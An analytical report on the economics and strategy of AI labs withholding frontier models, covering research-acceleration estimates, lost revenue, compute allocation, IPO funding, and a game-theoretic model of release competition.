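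| Customers take chips from research | 13 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

If both changes apply, so that algorithms provide half of progress and experiments take 40% of research time, withholding the model adds only about 0.9 months to the lead over the half-year.

### How much AI speeds up research in practice

The best evidence on a real lab's multiplier is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models improved 1.9 times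 as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

These figures describe Anthropic's overall pace, so they have to be converted into a multiplier on algorithmic research before they can be used in the gap model. If the pace doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, AI must have made algorithmic research about 2.6 times as fast to produce that speedup. The same conversion turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into roughly 1.5 to 4. The central estimate of 2.6 falls between the multipliers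 for Agent-1 and Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, but the range is too wide to show whether the scenario's timing was right.

Caution is needed because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Other causes can also speed up progress. Epoch AI attributes an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Outsiders also can't check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could become "a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). So the company at least believes its methods would help its rivals.

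Anthropic's estimates rose over the summer. In June it said Mythos 5 had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace. Its public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

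In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the acceleration is clear only when the results of Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. The speed-up was about 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the developer's safety and capability report on the model), and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9.

The dates suggest that withheld models did not cause the speed-up, although The Indian Express attributes it to them. Anthropic finished training the three recent unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026, but the acceleration METR was measuring began in October 2025. For most of that period, the company's researchers must have worked with earlier models. Customers could buy many of those, or would soon be able to, although Mythos Preview was a partial exception from February. The unreleased models are mainly evidence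 of how fast Anthropic was progressing, and their contribution to its research would show up in later models.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a piece of work when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic built the index from internal messages and documents and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such ratings.

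Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), assuming everything else took as long as before. The real effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check Claude's work.

OpenAI's evidence is similar in kind. In September the company said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own count, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. That figure measures how long the agents run and is weak evidence of how much they achieve. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level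 planning. OpenAI thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, but it didn't say by how much and warned that overall progress will probably increase less than its figures for code and experiments.

Nobody seems to have measured f for an open-weight developer. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Some followers already use Claude in their research, so f is probably well above 1. They can also afford to match OpenAI's median researcher, who uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. This would cost a follower with 200 researchers about $30 million a year, although heavy users at OpenAI use more than $7,000 a day.

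Informal polls of Anthropic's staff give the best clue to what followers lose by not having the strongest internal model. Staff using that model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the stronger model would speed up the company's research only slightly more than Mythos 5 did. If experiments take 40% of research time, doing the rest of the work 12 times as fast makes research 2.2 times as fast overall, compared with 2.0 times if the rest is done 6 times as fast. A follower limited to a model like Mythos 5 would therefore lose only 0.2 months of ordinary algorithmic progress each month.

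### Whether faster research feeds on itself

The analysis so far assumes constant multipliers. But better algorithms produce a better model, which may speed up research further. If this feedback is strong enough, m keeps rising inside the lab but stays constant for a follower that relies on released models, and each extra month of exclusive use adds more to the lead than the month before.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback has to be. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. Ignoring the revenue that better models bring in, this happens when

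r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, which they put at about 1. The term e is the proportional increase in research effort from using a model that scores one ECI point higher. The term c converts algorithmic efficiency into ECI points, and they estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if one more ECI point raised research effort by about 15%.

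They estimate that the actual increase in productivity is 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by spring 2026, by which time Claude's ECI score had risen 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 9% increase per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. The engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure is very likely below 9%.

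At 9%, the product of the three terms is about 0.6. A first improvement in algorithms then leads to a second round of improvements 0.6 times the size of the first, a third round 0.36 times the size of the first, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original improvement. Feedback this strong would enlarge a lab's advantage but would not make it grow without limit.

The calibration is rough, and the feedback seems to be getting stronger. If Anthropic's staff doubled their productivity with a model less than five ECI points better than Mythos 5, they gained more than 15% per point, enough to pass the threshold, but the polls are far too weak to establish that. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists called the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain step in this feedback, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.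 In November, METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

A lab can move fast without feedback this strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with another model, in which more productive researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Progress in that model amplifies itself when each round of improvement helps the next round more than the growing difficulty of research holds it back. A doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore not enough to tell whether its lead would keep growing.

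AI may also produce a burst of progress that soon stops. This could happen if AI is good at making chips run existing calculations faster but poor at inventing new model designs. If a lab's software already gets half the theoretical speed out of its chips, even a perfect optimiser can only double that speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. METR tested six AI models on a well-known exercise in training a small language model quickly, starting from a version people had already heavily optimised. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions.

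Followers could probably find many of the same easy improvements at low cost once they have a model as good as the one the leader used, whatever its source. A lead that comes from a burst of such improvements should therefore shrink after comparable models go on sale. The lead could outlast a release if it comes from stronger feedback, because the leader would by then have a better model in-house.

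Strong feedback could also help followers, since their models would speed up their research. The capability gap could then keep widening even as the follower takes fewer months to reach each successive level, much as in *AI 2027*.

### Comparison with a tenfold compute gap

Many followers have about a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the research advantage can be compared with that gap. Ten times as much training compute adds about 15 ECI points, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The frontier gains roughly that many in a year, so a tenfold compute gap equals about 12 months of ordinary progress.

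| How long the difference lasts | m − f needed if algorithms drive all progress | m − f needed if they drive half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1 |

With the more realistic half share, the leader's multiplier would have to exceed the follower's by 2 for a year before the research advantage mattered more than the compute gap. Withholding the model would matter that much only if releasing it would remove the entire difference. In the opening example, release would raise the follower's multiplier from 1.5 to 2.5 and leave the leader's at 3, so withholding accounts for a difference of only 1 and would take two years to have the same effect.

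Anthropic's present speed is well short of this. With a multiplier of 2.6, it would need 15 months to gain the equivalent of ten times the compute on a follower with no AI help, and five years on a follower with a multiplier of 2.2. If ideas get harder to find as fast as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a constant difference in multipliers would never produce that gain unless the leader's multiplier was at least ten times the follower's. Withholding could become more important than compute only if internal models became several times more useful for research than anything followers could get.

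The compute gap also affects the multipliers. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. A follower with the same model and a tenth of the chips could run perhaps 3,000, and would have fewer chips left for the experiments they proposed. Buying more agents through an API would not give it more compute for its own training runs. Some methods also help mainly at large scale. In one study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year in frontier-sized training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Epoch AI expects that running more of the best AIs could widen the leaders' advantage even if the compute gap stays the same. After a general release, followers would have the model but too few chips to get the same research out of it, so much of the difference between m and f would remain.

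## What a lab gives up and gains commercially by withholding

A lab that withholds a model loses sales from the first month, whether or not its lead grows. The best public evidence of what those sales are worth comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Its figures suggest that it could afford to withhold one model for six months, at a cost of several billion dollars. It could not stop selling frontier models altogether, because it needs revenue and investors to pay for the chips it has ordered.

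### What a month costs

On purely financial grounds, a lab should withhold a model if

value of the added lead > lost profit + harm to fundraising

Lost profit is the easiest of the three to estimate. It equals the lab's revenue, times the share that depends on the new model, times the margin, meaning the part of each dollar left after the costs of making the sale.

Suppose a lab has revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month. If 30% of that depends on the newest model and the lab's margin is 50%, withholding the model for a month costs the lab about $0.8 billion in profit. The revenue figure is close to Anthropic's actual pace, but the two percentages are guesses.

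Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, provides better figures. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or $5.65 billion a month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year after paying to run its models for customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing.

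The share of revenue a lab puts at risk by withholding new models is harder to estimate. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because many customers would have kept paying for the previous model if the new one had not been released.

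| Input | First guess | With Anthropic's figures | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | $5.4 billion (rounded) | $5.65 billion (reported) | $5.65 billion (reported) |
| Share that depends on the new model | 30% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) | 80% (from the reported share) |
| Margin | 50% (assumed) | 66% (estimated from the accounts) | 66% (estimated from the accounts) |
| Lost profit per month | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.0 billion |

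A lab would lose much less by withholding a model only slightly better than what it already sells, which may be one reason Anthropic was content to leave Model 2 unreleased.

Withholding a model used to be cheaper. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) put Anthropic's margin after server costs at minus 94% in 2024, meaning the company spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar of sales. A lab in that position saves money in the short run by not selling. The rumour that Anthropic had kept Claude 3.5 Opus for internal use dates from that year, and the economics made it at least plausible. The economics in 2026 would not favour the same decision.

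### Old models lose their value

A lab probably loses more each month the longer it withholds a model. At first, customers still have the lab's previous model, which may be among the best on sale. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four to six months, by Epoch AI's estimates. In the 2025 data that Eastwood describes, open models cost 87% less to run, yet closed models still took nearly 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

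More recent figures suggest that customers now give cheap models most of their routine work and pay extra for the best closed models where quality matters. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. A lab that sells only ageing models first loses the work where quality matters, which is more profitable than routine work.

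Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic lost 10% of its revenue in the first month of a hold, 20% in the second, and so on up to 60% in the sixth. At a 66% margin, the first month would cost less than $0.4 billion, but all six together would cost $7.8 billion. A few weeks of safety testing would therefore cost much less than a long reservation.

Many of Anthropic's customers also have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). Anthropic depends heavily on these customers spending more each year. For every $100 customers paid it a year earlier, they now pay about $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

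Companies build software around a particular model, so switching takes work, and most would probably wait out a short delay. But a company that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model has less reason to come back. If customers feared that a lab would stop offering its newest models, the careful ones would design their systems to work with several suppliers. The lab would then find it harder to keep customers for any model it sells, including those it never meant to withhold.

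Some evidence suggests that customers react to problems much milder than a withheld model. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to Fable's data retention rules, an unpopular run of Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. In September, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos after complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals. Axios reported that the new safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often.

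### Chips for customers or for research

A lab can use the same chips to serve customers, train models or run research agents. Anthropic told investors that it treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It does not disclose how it decides the split, but Tom's Hardware estimated what the split was in the first half of 2026.

| Use | Cost | Share of computing costs |
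|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | Up to $0.64 billion | Up to 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |

If Anthropic had served no paying customers, it could have given research about 40% more compute. That would have gained it less than two months of ordinary progress, by the rough rule that ten times as much compute is worth 12 months. It would also have given up $16.3 billion of revenue.

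Anthropic took in almost seven dollars in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Even after other costs, that is enough to buy far more computing power than serving those customers used. The new capacity takes time to arrive, because Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. By withholding a model, the lab could do a little more research now, but it would give up the chance to do much more in a year or so.

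If AI progress continues at an ordinary pace, a lab should sell access to its model and use the revenue to buy more chips. A lab that expects to automate AI research within months might reasonably prefer to use its existing chips for research now, since the most important work could be over by the time new ones arrive. The commercial case for withholding therefore depends a lot on how soon the lab's leaders expect automated research. Outsiders can't observe that expectation, and it may well be wrong.

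A lab can also move chips from customers to research without withdrawing the model. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its computing power. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that a lab in this position has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity. Cutting the chips for paying customers by a quarter would have given Anthropic's research about 10% more chips. If the lab made the cut by raising prices, the customers who valued the model least would leave first, and revenue would fall by less than a quarter.

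Rationing gives the lab extra research time but does little to hold back followers. A developer that wants a model's answers as training data will probably pay more for them than an ordinary customer would.

### Who pays for the next cluster

Research also depends on sales, because customers and investors pay for the next generation of chips. By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup the spending.

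Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then received about $79.4 billion from its public listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to technology companies, several of which supply its chips. The total of roughly $237 billion is more than three times the $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months.

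Anthropic's computing bills will grow later. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing contracts will cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Without sales, the cash would cover those five for little more than two years, leaving nothing for salaries or the other contracts. Anthropic can cancel a contract with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but its contracts with Google and Amazon oblige it to pay whether it uses the chips or not.

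Observers disagree about how much Anthropic depends on investors. Primack (2026) writes in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that AI companies need more investment because revenue is not keeping pace with spending. thezvi points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had $131 billion of it. Both can be right, because Anthropic has not yet had to pay for most of what it ordered.

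The possible harm to fundraising is much larger than the lost profit, and harder to predict. Investors value a company like Anthropic mainly for its future growth, so they may react strongly to signs of a slowdown. In October, some of them cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event (Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). Share prices were falling generally at the time, and Anthropic was back near $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so the drop can't show the effect of slower growth alone. Still, the $500 billion drop was more than sixty times the cost of the six-month hold in the example.

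A lower valuation costs a lab money when it sells new shares. To raise $100 billion, a lab worth $2 trillion has to sell about 5% of its shares, while one worth $1.5 trillion has to sell about 6.7%. The extra 1.7% is worth about $25 billion at the lower valuation. If withholding a model caused a fall of that size just before a lab needed to raise money, the fall would cost the lab about three times the lost profit in the example.

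According to thezvi, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Investors who believe that might welcome a decision to keep a strong research model in-house, if they trust the company's account of what the model can do.

### Stock listings

In March, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to time the release of their strongest models to suit their planned stock market listings. A company about to sell shares has good reason to show investors its best product and fast growth. That incentive may have influenced Anthropic when it loosened Fable's safeguards weeks before filing, though customers had asked for the change anyway.

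OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave AI safety as the reason. While it remains private, the company doesn't have to explain a delayed model to public shareholders every quarter, but it still has to satisfy private investors.

After a listing, Anthropic's shareholders can sell if they dislike a decision, but they can't overrule it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and an independent trust generally elects the majority of the board. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated public purpose. Its directors could therefore defend a costly delay more easily than those of an ordinary company.

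On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". In one recent precedent, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to improve its safeguards against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay shows some willingness to lose time for security, but it did not require Anthropic to withhold a finished model from customers who were ready to pay for it.

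Anthropic's business partners may be harder to ignore than its small shareholders. Amazon and Google own shares in the company, sell it computing power and resell Claude (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). They would lose resale income if Anthropic withheld its best models, and Anthropic cannot easily replace them as suppliers.

### AI that is too valuable to sell

So far, the lab has had to choose between selling access to the model and using it for research. In July 2026, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* proposed that a lab might instead keep its best model to build its own products.

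The argument depends on the size of the lead. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several are level, competition drives down the price of access, and they should sell products built on their models. A lab with a narrow lead might do best to withhold its newest model and use it to build software that competitors can't match with older models. Big Technology thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position that summer, and both already had products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code.

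In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain sells its best models while its lead is small and withholds them once its lead is large. The two accounts differ because Big Technology focuses on profits, which a lab with a long lead can earn by selling access at a high price, while OpenBrain wants to use its models to speed up research.

The product strategy has several problems. A narrow lead may last only a month or two, which leaves little time to build a product and win customers, even if AI writes most of the code. The lab would also compete with companies that buy its models. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and the company expects usage-based sales to remain "the substantial majority" of its total. Big Technology concedes that withholding would probably destroy the labs' API revenue just as they prepare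 to go public.

Followers could still learn from the products, especially a coding tool. Products in narrower fields would reveal less, but each would bring in less revenue than a general model that thousands of companies adapt to their own needs.

Altman rejected the idea in an interview that week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, adding that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". Reversing that position later would be embarrassing, but the statement doesn't commit OpenAI to releasing any particular model by a given date. Four months later, the company was still keeping its mathematics model internal.

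### Middle courses

A lab can keep much of the revenue without offering its best model to everyone. It can train a smaller model on the withheld model's answers and sell that, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini. The smaller model costs less to run, so the lab can serve more customers with the same chips. This works as long as the smaller model is at least as good as what rivals sell.

A lab could also sell the full model to a few partners at a high price. Anthropic's five largest customers paid it about $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a lab might keep a good part of its revenue by selling to only a few buyers. It would have to exclude companies that resell access or build the model into products for the public, or else limit what those companies offer. Anthropic has not named those five customers, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue would remain under these restrictions.

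The lab can also release the model late, after making it cheaper to run. In leaked drafts of its announcement, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and planned to make it much more efficient before any general release. It planned to start with a small group of customers and expand access gradually. Delaying an expensive model costs the lab less, because it could not have served many customers profitably at the start. The lab still loses the months when the model is furthest ahead of its competitors and customers will pay the most for it.

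A lab can combine these options over a model's life by giving a few partners access first, then offering everyone a smaller version, and finally offering the full model once it is cheap to serve. For most models, this is likely to earn more than withholding them completely, while still giving the lab some months of exclusive use.

### When full withholding would pay

Withholding also has to add more to a lab's lead than the same money would if spent another way. The $7.8 billion that a six-month hold costs in the example would have more than doubled Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026. By the same rough rule as before, that extra computing is worth a little over four months of progress. Withholding probably delays followers by a few months per model, so at 2026 prices it looks like a poor bargain or at best an even one.

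In practice, a lab can't turn money into chips that quickly, as Anthropic's large cash reserve suggests. This makes withholding more attractive than the calculation implies. But extra chips would put the lab further ahead of all its rivals, whereas withholding mainly hurts those that would have relied on its model.

Keeping a model off the market for good, without selling even a smaller version, would make commercial sense under four conditions:

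1. The model speeds up research so much that chips are worth more to the lab there than in serving customers.
2. Followers cannot get similar help elsewhere, which requires that no rival releases a comparable model.
3. The lab can pay its bills in the meantime from cash, another business or government funding.
4. Its investors accept lower sales now in return for a larger payoff later.

Anthropic could meet the third condition for a single model, but not if it stopped selling its new models altogether. It did not clearly meet the first condition in late 2026, when Claude still did none of Anthropic's research with full autonomy. OpenAI has not published its accounts, but in plans reported in 2025 it expected to lose $47 billion in 2028 even with $100 billion of revenue. Unless its prospects have changed greatly since, it would probably rely on investors even more.

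Google and Meta can more easily go without AI revenue because advertising and other businesses can pay for their chips. Yet Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available two weeks after announcing it. A lab that can afford to withhold a model still needs a reason to think its research is worth more than the sales.

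## How competition between closed labs pushes models into release

Even a lab that can afford to withhold its best model may lose customers if a rival sells a comparable one. Followers can also learn from the rival's model almost as well as they could from the withheld one if it were released. This pressure is probably one reason labs have released most withheld models within months. But it depends on several labs being close to the frontier, and on sales being worth more to them than the research advantage of withholding.

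### A game with two labs

Suppose labs A and B finish equally good models on the same day. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release its model or keep it internal for six months. Both labs use their models for research either way. Withholding a model also keeps it from followers and frees the chips that would have served customers.

The table gives A's payoff in billions of dollars, using invented figures. B's payoffs follow the same pattern.

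| | B releases | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | 6 | 10 |
| A withholds | 2 + g | 5 + G |

The numbers are profits from sales. A lab that withholds its new model still sells its older ones, but it sells less if its rival offers customers something better. G is the gain to A's research from withholding when B also withholds, and g is the gain when B releases. G is larger because, when B releases, followers can use B's model, so A gains little beyond the spare chips.

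If G = 2 and g = 1, each lab gets 7 when both withhold and 6 when both release. But whatever B does, A does better by releasing. It gets 6 instead of 3 if B releases, and 10 instead of 7 if B withholds. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both labs release even though both would be better off if neither did.

Larger research gains change the result.

| Research gains | Stable outcome |
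|---|---|
| G below 5, g below 4 | Both release |
| G above 5, g below 4 | Both release or both withhold, depending on what each expects of the other |
| G above 5, g above 4 | Both withhold |

With G = 8 and g = 2, for example, a lab gets 13 if both withhold and only 10 if it alone releases. But if it expects its rival to release, it should release too, because it then gets 6 instead of 4. Both labs can keep withholding only as long as each trusts the other to do so. If one released by surprise, the other would probably release too, and followers need only one of the two models.

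A lab that is ahead has more freedom to delay a release. Suppose the model it sells is two months ahead of its rival's best, and its internal model is five months ahead. For the first two months, customers can't find a better product elsewhere. For the next three, the rival sells the better product, but the lab can retake the lead by releasing its internal model. After five months, the rival has matched that model too, and the lab can no longer sell it as the best on the market.

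A leading lab can safely withhold a model only until a rival catches up. If it waits longer, it needs research gains that outweigh the sales it loses. It also has to guess when the rival will catch up, because it cannot see the rival's internal models.

### Turnover at the top

The public record suggests that rivals catch up quickly. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led its index between February 2024 and June 2026, holding the lead for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4, the previous leader, had held it for 352 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition, though each new leader also improves on the last by a smaller margin than before.

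The seven-week figure understates how long labs led, because they often overtook their own models. Three of the six longest stays at the top, those of o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5, ended when OpenAI released a better model. Together, o1-mini and o1 kept OpenAI on top for more than six months. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's models also led from December 2025 until at least June 2026.

But OpenAI's lead over other companies was usually small. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro was 2.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, or about two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 15 points a year. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. A lab in OpenAI's position could have held back a model for a few weeks without losing the lead, but probably not for half a year. OpenAI stayed ahead by releasing new models,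 as the game would predict.

### How soon rivals matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic's hold on Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of how well a lab can guess its rivals' progress.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic opens Mythos Preview to partners and expects rivals to match it in 6 to 18 months |
| 23 April | OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 on general release |
| 30 April | AISI reports that GPT-5.5 has completed the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview |
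| Early June | Anthropic widens access to more than 200 companies and governments |
| 9 June | Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5 on general release |
| 12 June | The US government orders a suspension |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this 32-step attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), it succeeded in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. That difference is very weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, since two equally good models would differ by at least one success in about four out of five such comparisons. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

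OpenAI released a model of similar hacking ability about two weeks after the announcement, or two months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. Anthropic's estimate looked doubtful on the day of the announcement, when Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model.

Customers did not get those abilities in full, however, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave a less restricted one only to vetted security workers. Defenders thus kept some advantage over attackers, which they seem to have used. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

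*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for giving defenders early access to models. In its game, a lab's release policy determines how capable an attacker and a defender are over time. Defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, and gain nothing lasting if both sides get the same model. Early access remained the lab's best choice across a range of capability estimates, though these came from a panel of language models. Competition makes this policy harder to sustain, because a second lab can end the defenders' lead by releasing a comparable model without safeguards.

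### Why Anthropic released Fable 5

Anthropic went from a restricted preview to a general release in two months. Better safeguards, rivalry and lower costs could each explain this.

Anthropic says it released Fable 5 because its new safeguards had become robust enough, a condition it had set in April. In its bug bounty, more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across the board. As a further safeguard, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, which a lab that only wanted customers would probably not have done.

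The safeguards explain the timing of the release less well. Anthropic could have spent longer making them more precise, but it said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company released the model when it did because it had more confidence in the safeguards, and also because it wanted to make the model available "as soon as we could".

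Competition may explain why Anthropic hurried to release Fable 5. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out, Anthropic's best model on sale, Opus 4.7, was five points, or about four months, behind it on Epoch AI's index. Opus 4.8 narrowed the gap to three points in late May, and Fable 5 closed it. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, but GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 in Epoch AI's later table, so the two were effectively level. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for its stock listing just over a week before it released Fable 5.

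GPT-5.5 also weakened the safety case for waiting, because withholding Mythos Preview no longer kept such hacking ability within one company. Anthropic still waited almost seven weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, so competition did not force it to respond at once.

Cost probably mattered least. Fable 5 was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which made a wide release more practical. But it was still Anthropic's most expensive general release, at twice the price of its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also lacked the capacity to serve everyone. It planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge subscribers for usage. If Anthropic had been waiting for costs to fall, it would more likely have waited until it could serve its regular subscribers.

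The most likely explanation is that the safeguards made the release acceptable to Anthropic and determined what customers got, while competition and the upcoming listing led the company to release the model so soon. This is an inference from dates and public statements. If GPT-5.5 had come out in the autumn, Anthropic might still have released Fable 5 in June.

### Kimi K3 and open-weight competitors

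If every closed lab withheld its newest model, customers could still turn to open-weight models, which would keep improving. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. If open-weight developers kept that pace without access to new closed models, their best free models would match the closed labs' products within four to seven months after the labs stopped releasing. In the game, the 5 that each lab earns from old models when both withhold would then shrink.

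Moonshot's Kimi K3 made this threat more concrete in July 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Kimi K3 rivalled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Chinese open-weight models already held the top five places by weekly usage on the marketplace OpenRouter.

Kimi K3 was less competitive in the abilities that labs restrict. British and American government testers found it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. Axios contrasted its launch with Dario Amodei's remark ten weeks earlier that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, but the model's strong scores on other tests don't show that he was wrong.

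Open-weight models take a closed lab's routine work first, which leaves the lab more dependent on customers who will pay for the best model available. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. A lab that relied on the other 5% would soon have to release its newer models to keep those customers.

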